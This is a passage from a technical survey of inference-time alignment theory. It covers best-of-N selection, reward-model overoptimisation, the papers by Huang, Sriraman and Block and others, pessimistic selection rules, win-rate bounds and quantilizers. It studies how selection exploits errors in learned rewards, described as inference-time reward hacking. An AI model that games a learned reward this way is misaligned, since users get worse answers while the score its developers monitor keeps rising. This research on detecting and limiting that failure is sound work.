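Neither of these procedures is pessimistic, and Nika and colleagues note that poor coverage remains a problem for both. Either can be made pessimistic, though. Huang and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for fitting a reward first and then optimising it with a chi-squared penalty, and this version does not need the constant $V_{\max}$. Researchers are also studying other penalties, as in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*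 (2026).

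## Can choosing the best of N samples make the response worse?

Yes, it can. Best-of-$N$ returns the candidate with the highest learned reward. Drawing more candidates raises the chance that one of them is good, but also the chance that one is a bad response with a very high learned reward. If $N$ is large enough, the expected true reward can fall below that of a single response from the reference policy.

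Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this fall, which they called overoptimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters and fitted other reward models to its judgements, so they could track the gold score while maximising the fitted one. Maximising the fitted score eventually lowered the gold score, both with best-of-$N$ and with reinforcement learning. The results varied smoothly with the size of the fitted reward model, which let them predict the gold score. Larger policies gained less from selection but overoptimised by about the same amount.

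These were measurements, with no theorem about when the fall occurs or how large it can be. Huang and colleagues proved such a theorem in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* and gave a selection rule whose guarantee doesn't get worse as $N$ grows.

### Three kinds of response

Suppose that on some prompt 1% of the reference policy's responses are good, and their true and learned rewards are both 0.9. Another 0.01% are bad, with a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores them 1. For all other responses, both rewards are 0.5.

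Best-of-$N$ returns a bad response if at least one of the $N$ candidates is bad, which has probability $1-0.9999^N$. It returns a good response if the candidates include at least one good response and no bad ones, which has probability $0.9999^N-0.9899^N$.

| $N$ | Returns a good response | Returns a bad response | Expected learned reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
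| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |

The expected true reward peaks at about 0.86 near $N=380$. It falls below the reference policy's 0.504 beyond about $N=5{,}800$ and tends to zero as $N$ grows. The learned reward keeps rising, so a developer who monitors only that score would not notice the decline.

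*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the setting beyond which stronger selection stops helping the "hacking threshold", here $N\approx380$. The paper lists four ways the true reward can change as selection gets stronger, and this example and small variations of it produce all four. With the numbers above, the true reward rises and then falls. It would only rise without the bad responses, and only fall without the good ones. If the 1% were worthless and the 0.01% excellent, with the same scores, it would fall first and rise later. A developer who tried $N=10$ and $N=100$ would then wrongly conclude that selection can only do harm.

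### What no method can avoid

Huang and colleagues take the learned reward as given. They describe its quality on a prompt by a single number, the mean squared error on responses from the reference policy:

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y))^2\big].$$

In the example only the bad responses contribute, so $\varepsilon^2=0.0001\times1^2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. (Adding a constant to every score on a prompt doesn't change which response wins, so we can measure $\varepsilon$ after the shift that makes it smallest.)

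The theorems also involve the comparator's coverage coefficient $\mathcal C$. If the comparator is the reference policy restricted to good responses, it gives each of them 100 times its original probability, so $\mathcal C=100$.

Their lower bound applies to every selection method, however many candidates it draws. For any coverage level $\mathcal C$ of at least 16 that some policy reaches, there is a problem with error at most $\varepsilon$, and a comparator with coverage coefficient at most $\mathcal C$, on which the method's regret is at least

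$$\tfrac14\sqrt{\mathcal C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\mathcal C=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is 0.025.

The proof starts with a learned reward that is zero everywhere, so the scores contain no information. The method must still return responses from some distribution. If that distribution is far from the reference policy, there is a true reward under which the reference policy is better. If it is close, there is a true reward that favours a more distant comparator. In both cases, the true reward differs from the learned one mainly on responses the reference policy seldom gives, where a large error adds little to $\varepsilon^2$.

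The three-group example shows the same difficulty. A developer sees that 0.01% of the responses score 1. Drawing a huge number of candidates and returning one that scores 1 is the right choice if those responses really are that good, and the worst choice if they are worthless. The scores are identical in both cases, so the developer can't use extra computation to find out which case is true.

### Why the best-of-N bound has two terms

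For best-of-$N$, Huang and colleagues prove that once $N$ is at least of order $\mathcal C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi_N)\;\lesssim\;R_{\max}\,\frac{\mathcal C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N}\;+\;\sqrt N\,\varepsilon ,$$

where $\hat\pi_N$ is the best-of-$N$ policy and rewards run from 0 to $R_{\max}$.

The term that falls with $N$ is the loss from drawing too few candidates. To derive it, the proof uses a hypothetical selection rule that picks randomly from the same $N$ candidates in a way that imitates the comparator. With enough candidates, the imitation is nearly perfect, and the shortfall is roughly $\mathcal C/N$. Best-of-$N$ always returns the candidate with the highest learned reward, so its learned reward is at least as high as that of the hypothetical rule.

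The term that grows with $N$ comes from converting learned reward back into true reward. Best-of-$N$ can return a response only if it is among the $N$ candidates, so the probability of returning any given response is at most $N$ times its probability under the reference policy. The coverage coefficient of best-of-$N$ is therefore at most $N$, and the average error can grow by a factor of up to $\sqrt N$, to $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$.

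The growing term can't be removed from the theorem. For any $N$, there is a problem in which a bad response has probability $1/(2N)$ and the reward model overrates it by $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$, or by 1 if that is smaller. The overrating adds at most $\varepsilon^2/2$ to the squared error, but the response is among the candidates at least 39% of the time, and best-of-$N$ returns it whenever it is.

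The hard problem changes with $N$, however, so $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$ is an upper bound across many problems, and no single problem's loss follows that curve as $N$ grows. In the three-group example, the loss from overrating is 0.01 at $N=100$, where the bound is 0.1, and 0.63 at $N=10{,}000$, where the bound is 1. For most of that range, the loss grows in proportion to $N$.

### A slower rate, and when it improves

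Setting the two terms equal gives $N$ of order $(\mathcal C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$ and a regret of order $(\mathcal C\,\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, ignoring logarithms and the reward range. This regret shrinks like $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the lower bound for all methods shrinks like $\varepsilon$. Reducing regret tenfold therefore requires an $\varepsilon$ about 32 times smaller, compared with ten times smaller at the lower bound's rate. If $\varepsilon$ falls like one over the square root of the number of comparisons, that means 1,000 times as many comparisons instead of 100.

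Huang and colleagues show that best-of-$N$ cannot guarantee a better rate than $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Their construction has an infinite list of responses, each a quarter as probable as the one before, and a comparator that increasingly favours the rare ones. No method can find enough of the comparator's rare responses among few candidates, but best-of-$N$ returns overrated responses when there are many.

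The hard problem in this result can also depend on $N$. The result shows that no rule that sets $N$ from $\mathcal C$ and $\varepsilon$ alone can beat the slower rate in the worst case. It doesn't show that any single problem is hard for every $N$, so a developer who can measure the true reward and tune $N$ on the task at hand may do much better than that rate.

Best-of-$N$ has a better guarantee under *uniform coverage*. The uniform coefficient $\mathcal C_\infty$ is the largest value of $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for any response, whereas $\mathcal C$ is an average. For $N\ge\mathcal C_\infty$ the bound becomes

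$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi_N)\;\lesssim\;R_{\max}\,e^{-N/\mathcal C_\infty}+\sqrt N\,\varepsilon .$$

The regret from having too few candidates now shrinks exponentially with $N$, so a moderate $N$ is enough. With $N$ of order $\mathcal C_\infty\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{\mathcal C_\infty}\,\varepsilon$ up to a logarithmic factor, which matches the lower bound's dependence on $\varepsilon$. In general, $\mathcal C_\infty$ can be exponentially larger than $\mathcal C$, but the two are equal when the comparator is the reference policy restricted to a set of acceptable responses, as in the example and in tasks with right and wrong answers.

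### Do the bounds guarantee an improvement in the example?

With all constants set to 1 and $R_{\max}=1$, the bounds compare with the actual regret as follows.

| $N$ | Actual regret | General bound | Bound under uniform coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Selection provably improves on the reference policy when the regret bound is smaller than the difference between the comparator's reward and the reference policy's, which here is $0.9-0.504\approx0.40$. The general bound never gets below 0.68, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement at any $N$. The uniform bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.17 at $N=460$, where the true gain is 0.35. At $N=10{,}000$ neither bound guarantees a gain, and the reward is 0.17 lower than the reference policy's.

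Setting the constants to 1 makes the theorem's bound look tighter than it is. With the explicit constants and smaller terms from the proof, the lowest bound in the example is about 0.42, at $N\approx360$. This is just above the room for improvement, so the full theorem doesn't guarantee any gain against this comparator, even though best-of-$N$ raises the reward by 70% at that point. The theorem does roughly predict the best number of candidates: the uniform bound is lowest at about 360, and the true optimum is about 380.

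### Selecting with a chi-squared penalty

In best-of-$N$, $N$ controls both how extensively the method searches and how heavily it relies on the scores. Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which separates the two. A parameter $\beta$ sets how heavily the method relies on the scores, and $N$ only has to be large enough.

The method aims at the policy that maximises expected learned reward minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, the penalty that $\chi$PO applies during training. That policy has a simple form:

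$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\max\Big\{\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\Big\}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is a cutoff. Responses that score below it get probability zero, and the probability of any other response is multiplied by a factor proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. The probabilities have to sum to 1, which fixes $\lambda$.

Nobody can compute $\lambda$ exactly, because that would require a sum over all possible responses. The algorithm estimates it from samples:

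1. Draw $N$ responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the $\hat\lambda$ for which the factors $\max\{(\hat r-\hat\lambda)/\beta,0\}$ average 1 over these responses. Sorting the scores makes this quick.
3. Set $M=(R_{\max}-\hat\lambda)/\beta$, the largest factor that any response could have.
4. Draw $N$ fresh responses and go through them in order, accepting each with probability equal to its factor divided by $M$. Return the first one accepted.
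5. If the algorithm accepts none of them, return one more draw from the reference policy.

Steps 3 and 4 are rejection sampling, a standard way to turn samples from one distribution into samples from another.

In the example with $\beta=0.001$, the cutoff is $\lambda\approx0.802$. Ordinary responses score 0.5, which is below the cutoff, so they get probability zero. The method multiplies the probability of good responses by 98 and that of bad responses by 198, so it returns a good response 98% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. The expected true reward is about 0.88. Once $N$ is large enough for $\hat\lambda$ to be accurate and for step 4 to accept a response, adding more candidates does not change this value. Best-of-10,000 instead multiplies the probability of a bad response by about 6,300.

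Rejection sampling here accepts one candidate in 198 on average, but the theorem requires about $\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}\log\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta\varepsilon}\approx11{,}500$ candidates with the constant set to 1. Some extra computation is unavoidable, because any method that attains the faster rate needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ candidates.

### The penalty still has to be right

Up to a constant, the regret bound for InferenceTimePessimism is the sum of the same three terms as for $\chi$PO: $\sqrt{\mathcal C}\,\varepsilon$, $\beta\,\mathcal C$ and $\varepsilon^2/\beta$. Setting $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{\mathcal C}$ makes the terms equal and gives a regret of order $\sqrt{\mathcal C}\,\varepsilon$. This matches the lower bound up to a constant and depends on the average coefficient $\mathcal C$ rather than $\mathcal C_\infty$. In the example, this $\beta$ is 0.001 and each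 term is 0.1. With constants set to 1, the regret is at most 0.3, which guarantees a gain of at least 0.10 over the reference policy. The actual gain is 0.38.

Huang and colleagues call the method scaling-monotonic, which means that the bound continues to hold as $N$ grows. Performance can still drop with $N$ if it starts out better than the bound, and a badly chosen $\beta$ can make the bound worthless. For large $N$, the example gives:

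| $\beta$ | Returns a bad response | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.66 |
| 0.004 | 1.2% | 0.89 |
| 0.001 | 2% | 0.88 |
| 0.0001 | 11% | 0.80 |
| 0.00001 | 100% | 0.00 |

With $\beta=0.00001$ the method returns only bad responses, which is worse than best-of-10,000. This is consistent with the theorem, since $\varepsilon^2/\beta$ is then 10. But for $\beta$ between 0.0001 and 0.004, a fortyfold range, the reward stays at 0.80 or more, so a rough guess at $\beta$ can be good enough.

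Setting $\beta$ by the formula requires knowing $\varepsilon$ and $\mathcal C$ for the given prompt. Measuring $\varepsilon$ requires true rewards, and $\mathcal C$ depends on how often the reference policy produces responses as good as the comparator's. A developer who can check some answers could tune $\beta$ on those instead, but could tune $N$ for best-of-$N$ the same way. The practical case for InferenceTimePessimism therefore depends on whether $\beta$ is easier to set well than $N$, and in particular whether one $\beta$ works for many prompts.

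### What happened on real models

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and the college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Open models with up to about 7 billion parameters generated roughly 20,000 responses to each prompt. Four reward models, ranging in size from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to ARMO-RM, scored the responses.

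The table gives some of the changes in accuracy as percentages of the reference policy's accuracy, so a gain of 50% would take a model from 40% correct to 60%.

| Model and task | Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism, best $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | OASST | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
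| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | ARMO-RM | +21.7% | +26.7% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | ARMO-RM | +102.1% | +91.4% |

Their full results cover 44 combinations of model, task and reward model. Best-of-8,192 did worse than the reference policy in nine of them, and in five of those the gap was more than twice the reported error. All nine used OASST, the weakest reward model, so overoptimisation does occur on real models, but in these tests only with that reward model. InferenceTimePessimism scored higher than best-of-8,192 in 28 combinations and lower in 15, with one tie, though many of the differences are within the noise.

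For one GSM8K prompt, the paper plots the scores of correct and incorrect answers separately. ARMO-RM gave its highest scores to correct answers, so best-of-$N$ would be certain to succeed there with enough candidates. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be too cautious in such cases.

The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism because the table uses its best $\beta$ while $N$ is fixed at a large value. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-$N$ performs about as well when $N$ is well chosen. They attribute this to answers in these tasks being either right or wrong, which gives $\mathcal C=\mathcal C_\infty$, a case where the theory predicts tuned best-of-$N$ to be near-optimal. The experiments therefore support the claim that best-of-$N$ can degrade at large $N$, but they hardly test the claim that it is suboptimal even when tuned. A trial on AlpacaEval-2.0, a set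 of open-ended requests, could have tested the second claim, but with 128 questions and five repetitions it was too noisy to separate the methods.

Sriraman and Block (2026) say in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that optimally tuned best-of-$N$ mostly beat the chi-squared method in those experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed. Block also worked on the earlier paper. They think the suboptimality result is an artefact of its assumptions, and they prove that tuned best-of-$N$ is optimal when success means win rate. They agree that overoptimisation at large $N$ is real.

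### Can the scores show how cautious to be?

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) repeated the comparison on the same three benchmarks with up to 1,024 candidates. They also tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model on open-ended instructions, treating a second reward model's scores as the true reward. As $N$ grew, best-of-$N$ often overoptimised, while InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early and missed gains where the reward model was reliable.

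Best-of-Tails sets the degree of caution for each prompt. A KL penalty leads to *soft best-of-$N$*, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is now a temperature. A chi-squared penalty makes the weight grow only linearly with the score. Best-of-Tails uses a family of penalties that runs from KL at $\alpha = 1$ to chi-squared at $\alpha = 2$. It uses the highest candidate scores to estimate how densely scores cluster near the maximum, and moves towards the cautious chi-squared rule if many responses score near the top, or towards the exponential rule if high scores are rare. In the paper's tests, this reached higher true rewards than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the decline that best-of-$N$ shows at large $N$.

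The theory behind Best-of-Tails is weaker than these results because it compares upper bounds on regret, and the rule with the smaller upper bound may not have the smaller regret. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates, and that their formula for $\alpha$ is a heuristic. You also can't tell from the shape of the score distribution which high scores are wrong, so in the three-group example the method would behave the same whether the 0.01% of responses with a score of 1 were worthless or excellent.

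Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, bring in outside information. Their target distribution is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,e^{\beta\hat r(x,y)},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have new meanings. The factor with $\beta$ tilts the reference policy towards high scores, as soft best-of-$N$ does. The exponent $\alpha$ tempers it. With $\alpha$ above 1, the method trusts the reference model's own judgement more and marks down responses that it finds improbable. This protects against errors on rare responses, but it also penalises responses that are good and unusual. To approximate the target, the program draws candidates as usual and then picks one with probability proportional to $e^{(\alpha-1)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+\beta\hat r}$.

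Wang and colleagues choose the weights by gradient ascent on a small set of prompts for which they know the true reward, such as mathematics problems with reference answers. If using a reward model gives worse responses than ignoring it, $\beta$ can become negative. A small calibration set can miss rare failures. If every prompt were like the three-group example, 50 prompts with 100 candidates each would include a bad response only 39% of the time. The rest of the time, the calibration data would give no reason for caution.

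The same approach can combine several reward models, but the gain in accuracy depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose each model identifies the better of two answers 84% of the time. Under the paper's Gaussian assumptions, combining four models raises accuracy to 98% if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models reach only 90%, and adding more models cannot raise accuracy above 92%.

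Several other papers study how pessimism can work or fail. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that a suitable form of pessimism strictly improves on best-of-$N$ when rewards are linear and responses follow a Gaussian distribution. In the same setting, a developer loses little by drawing fewer candidates. Even a selector that knew the true reward would gain only in proportion to the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, which is 2.5 for $N=100$ and 3.9 for $N=10{,}000$.

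*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes a case where pessimism fails. The learner keeps every reward function consistent with its data and scores each response by the lowest value any of them assigns. If each candidate gets a zero from at least one of these functions, all candidates tie at zero and the learner can't pick out the good one.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) addresses the error in the scores directly, by collecting new labels and recalibrating the reward before training on it. Its regret bound again combines a coverage factor with the remaining error. The method chooses which responses to label to keep the coverage factor small, which a developer with a fixed reward model can't do.

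## Does the answer change if success means winning comparisons?

The answer changes in part. If success means beating a response from the reference policy, best-of-$N$ with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, although it is suboptimal in the worst case for expected reward. Too large an $N$ still makes responses worse. A policy can win almost all its comparisons and still have a very low average true reward.

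### How often the best of N beats one more draw

The *win rate* $W(\pi)$ is the probability that a response from policy $\pi$ beats a fresh response from the reference policy to the same prompt, with a tie counting as half a win. The reference policy itself has a win rate of 50%.

Suppose the ranker never makes a mistake and no two responses tie. Draw $N+1$ responses, give the first $N$ to best-of-$N$ and leave the last one to the reference policy. Each of the $N+1$ is equally likely to be the best, so the reference policy wins with probability $1/(N+1)$ and

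$$W(\hat\pi_N)=\frac{N}{N+1}.$$

Four candidates give a win rate of 80%, nine give 90% and 99 give 99%.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that best-of-$N$'s win rate against a single draw from the same model is at most $N/(N+1)$ when ties can occur. Suppose a model has only two possible answers and picks each with equal probability. For large $N$, best-of-$N$ almost always returns the better answer, but the single draw matches it half the time. Counting a tie as half a win, the win rate never exceeds 75%. The shortfall from $N/(N+1)$ is at most $(N-1)/2$ times the probability of the most likely response, which is negligible for long free-form answers.

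### How far best-of-N moves from the reference policy

Researchers often plot a method's win rate or reward against its KL divergence from the reference policy. For best-of-$N$, they have commonly calculated this divergence as $\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$. In the derivation, $u$ is a response's percentile, from 0 to 1, among the reference policy's responses. Under the reference policy $u$ is uniform, and under best-of-$N$ it has density $Nu^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log N+(N-1)\log u$ under best-of-$N$, which gives the formula because $\log u$ has average $-1/N$.

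This derivation assumes that every response has negligible probability. Beirami and colleagues show that in general the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. In the coin-flip example, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2\approx0.69$, while the formula gives 5.9 at $N=1{,}000$. The formula is nearly exact when the candidates are unlikely to include the same response twice. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", it was well above the true value at about 20 candidates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, among others, used the formula, so their plots can overstate how far best-of-$N$ moved from the reference policy.

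### Counting misranked pairs

The bounds on expected reward measure the learned reward's accuracy by its squared error. Sriraman and Block object that squared error is poorly suited to a score trained on comparisons and used only for ranking. Doubling every learned reward changes the squared error but not which candidate wins, and no one observes the true numerical reward needed to compute that error.

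They use the *pairwise error* instead. Let $\phi_r(y,y')$ be 1 if $r(y)>r(y')$, ½ if the two are equal, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}=\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big|\phi_{\hat r}(y,y')-\phi_{r^*}(y,y')\big|.$$

Without ties, this is the fraction of pairs from the reference policy that the learned reward puts in the wrong order.

In the three-group example, 1% of responses are good, 0.01% are bad but have the highest learned reward, and the rest are ordinary. The learned reward misranks a pair only if exactly one of the two responses is bad, so the pairwise error is about $2\times0.0001=0.0002$. Lowering the learned reward of the good responses from 0.9 to 0.55, still above the ordinary 0.5, doesn't change the ranking, the pairwise error or the behaviour of best-of-$N$, but it raises the squared error 13-fold.

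Small squared error doesn't imply small pairwise error either. If most responses are almost equally good, a little noise in the scores is enough to scramble their order.

Both the pairwise error and the win rate in this theory compare true rewards, so the better response always wins, however small its advantage. Human raters sometimes choose the worse response. In the three-group example, best-of-1,000 has a 90% win rate by this definition. If people chose according to the Bradley–Terry model with the same rewards, they would prefer its responses only about 58% of the time, because a good response's reward is just 0.4 higher than an ordinary one's.

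### A guarantee of improvement without a comparator

Since best-of-$N$ makes no response more than $N$ times as likely, it encounters misranked pairs at most $N$ times as often, and its win rates under the learned and true rewards differ by at most $N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$. If the learned reward has no ties, best-of-$N$ wins $N/(N+1)$ of comparisons under that reward, and so

$$W(\hat\pi_N)\;\ge\;\frac{N}{N+1}-N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} .$$

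This inequality follows from the two results and guarantees an improvement over the reference policy whenever its right-hand side exceeds ½. With a pairwise error of 1%, nine candidates guarantee a win rate of at least 81%. With an error of 5%, the best guarantee is 60%, with three or four candidates. If the error exceeds about 8.3%, the inequality guarantees no improvement for any $N$.

The best $N$ by this inequality is about $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}}-1$, which is small unless the ranker is very accurate. That doesn't prove a larger $N$ is harmful, because the inequality allows for the worst case, in which selection encounters misranked pairs as often as possible.

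### The regret bound and its proof

Sriraman and Block bound the win-rate regret, $W(\pi^*)-W(\hat\pi_N)$, against any comparator. Their measure of coverage is the *excess mass*

$$\mathcal E_M(\pi^*)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\max\left\{\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-M,\;0\right\}\right],$$

which is the part of the comparator's probability that lies above $M$ times the reference policy's. A comparator that draws from the best 1% of responses has no excess mass once $M$ reaches 100.

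For every $M\ge1$, the proof gives

$$W(\pi^*)-W(\hat\pi_N)\;\le\;\mathcal E_M(\pi^*)+(M+N)\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+\tfrac12e^{-N/M}.$$

It splits the regret into three parts.

1. Replace the comparator by the closest policy that never exceeds $M$ times the reference policy's probabilities. This moves a fraction $\mathcal E_M(\pi^*)$ of its probability, and moving a fraction $p$ can't change a win rate by more than $p$. Judging the capped policy by the learned reward instead of the true one costs at most another $M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$.
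2. Compare the capped policy with best-of-$N$ under the learned reward. As in the proof for expected reward, best-of-$N$ does at least as well as an imitation of that policy built from the same $N$ candidates. The imitation falls short of the capped policy by at most $\frac12e^{-N/M}$.
3. Convert the learned win rate of best-of-$N$ back into a true win rate, at a cost of at most $N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$.

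In the three-group example, a comparator that returns only good responses has a win rate of 99.5%. With $M=100$, the bound is lowest near $N=320$, where it is 0.104, which guarantees a win rate of at least 89%. The actual win rate is 94%. The corresponding theorem for expected reward, with its constants included, does not guarantee any gain in this example.

The distinction between comparator and *opponent* matters when responses are compared with those of a different model, as in benchmarks that use GPT-4. The comparator $\pi^*$ sets the standard for regret, while the opponent supplies the other response in each comparison. For an opponent that gives no response more than $L$ times its probability under the reference policy, Sriraman and Block prove a similar bound with the error term multiplied by $L$. If the opponent often writes answers that the reference policy almost never produces,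 $L$ can be so large that the bound is useless.

### No method can do much better

For any selection method and any $\varepsilon$ below ½, Sriraman and Block construct a problem with pairwise error at most $\varepsilon$ and a comparator for which the regret is at least

$$\tfrac16\,\min_{M\ge1}\big\{M\varepsilon+\mathcal E_M(\pi^*)\big\}.$$

In this problem the learned reward is the same for every response. The true reward is 1 on a small set of responses, chosen so that the method seldom returns them, and 0 on all others. The comparator returns responses from that set much more often. The learned reward treats all responses as tied, but the set is so small that the pairwise error stays below $\varepsilon$. (The proof assumes that no single response has positive probability, so that a set of exactly the right size exists.)

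Setting $N=M\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})$ in the upper bound gives almost the same expression, with $M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ multiplied by about $1+\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})$. Best-of-$N$ is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor, provided the developer knows enough to choose $N$. This factor is about 9.5 when $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}=0.0002$.

Huang and colleagues' result that best-of-$N$ can't beat the $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ rate still holds for expected reward. Their construction relies on rare responses with large true rewards or large errors. When success is measured by win rate, a rare response can win or lose only one comparison at a time, however large its reward.

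The number of candidates also can't be much smaller. If only one response in $M$ is good, any method needs on the order of $M$ candidates to match a comparator that always returns a good one, even with a perfect learned reward.

### Drawing from the top 1/M

Best-of-$N$ still overoptimises when success is measured by win rate. In the three-group example, its win rate peaks at about 95% near $N=390$, falls below 50% at about $N=6{,}900$ and then tends to zero. Expected reward peaks at a similar value, about $N=380$.

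To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose ranking the $N$ candidates by learned reward and returning one at random from the top $N/M$, rounded up. With many candidates, this amounts to sampling from the top $1/M$ of the reference policy's responses by learned reward. However large $N$ is, no response can become more than $M$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The rule comes from maximising the learned reward minus a penalty on excess mass. With a large enough penalty, the best solution gives the top-scoring responses exactly $M$ times their original probability and the rest zero.

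An older proposal, the quantilizer, works similarly. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed it for agents whose utility function leaves out something their operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without considering whether it causes a crash.

The regret bound for the top-$1/M$ rule is

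$$W(\pi^*)-W(\hat\pi_M)\;\lesssim\;\mathcal E_M(\pi^*)+M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+\frac1N .$$

The error term has $M$ where the best-of-$N$ term has $N$, so it does not grow with the number of candidates. The table shows the three-group example with $M=100$.

| $N$ | Win rate of best-of-$N$ | Win rate of the top-1% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.6% | 96.8% |
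| 100,000 | 0.0% | 98.1% |

The top-1% rule tends to 98.5%, because 1% of the responses in the top 1% are bad. At $N=100$ the two methods are identical.

The slow approach to 98.5% shows that the $1/N$ term holds only if no responses tie in learned reward. The proof breaks ties at random and then counts the selected response's lucky tie-break as an advantage, even though the response would only tie with an equal opponent. Suppose one response in a million is good, all others tie, and $M$ is a million. With $N = 1{,}000$ candidates, the chance of drawing a good response is only 0.1%, so the regret is about 0.5, while $1/N$ is 0.001. In tied problems like this one, once $N$ is well above $M$, the regret from finite sampling shrinks like $\sqrt{M/N}$, which is the rate Sriraman and Block give for general opponents.

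The developer still has to choose $M$. With unlimited candidates, the win rate in the example is 54% at $M=10$ and 90% at $M=1{,}000$. At $M=10{,}000$ the rule returns only bad responses.

Beirami and colleagues analyse a similar rule, which keeps drawing responses until one passes a score threshold. If the threshold admits the top $1/M$ of responses, the rule has a win rate of $1-\frac1{2M}$ under a perfect ranker without ties, a KL divergence of $\log M$ from the reference policy, and an average of $M$ draws. Winning 99% of comparisons requires $M=50$, which gives a divergence of 3.9. Best-of-$N$ needs 99 candidates for the same win rate and has a slightly lower divergence of 3.6, but it can make a rare overrated response up to 99 times as likely, compared with 50 times for the threshold rule. This maximum increase matters more than the KL divergence for protection against such errors.

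InferenceTimePessimism, the chi-squared rule designed for expected reward, can have a much lower win rate than the top-$1/M$ rule because it depends on the size of the score differences. In the original three-group example it does almost as well, with a win rate of 98.3% at $\beta=0.004$. When the good responses' learned reward drops from 0.9 to 0.55, the chi-squared rule puts much more weight on the bad responses, whose learned reward is 1. Even at the best $\beta$, it then returns a bad response 9% of the time and wins only 90% of comparisons, while the top-1% rule still wins 98.5%.

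### What a high win rate can hide

Suppose the bad responses in the three-group example recommend a fatal dose of a drug, so their true reward is −1,000 instead of 0. They already ranked last, so the pairwise error and every win rate stay the same. The top-1% rule still wins 98.5% of comparisons, but its average true reward falls from 0.89 to about −9.1, well below the reference policy's average of 0.40.

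Sriraman and Block prove a general version of this. For any selection method, they construct problems in which the pairwise error and the comparator's excess mass are arbitrarily small, but the loss in expected reward is arbitrarily large. Their construction uses unbounded rewards.

The gap can be large even if all rewards lie between 0 and 1. For example, 99% of answers to a question might be useless, with a reward of 0, while 0.5% are barely better, with a reward of 0.01, and 0.5% are correct, with a reward of 1. A reward model that swaps the last two groups has a pairwise error of 0.00005. With enough candidates, best-of-$N$ always returns a barely better answer. That answer wins 99.25% of comparisons, close to the 99.75% for a correct answer, but gets only 1% of the attainable reward.

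### Win rate or expected reward?

Sriraman and Block favour win rate for open-ended tasks such as dialogue and creative writing. Developers usually use comparisons both to train reward models and to evaluate open-ended responses, and it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists when nobody can observe it. For tasks with right or wrong answers, the win-rate and reward objectives agree up to a constant factor.

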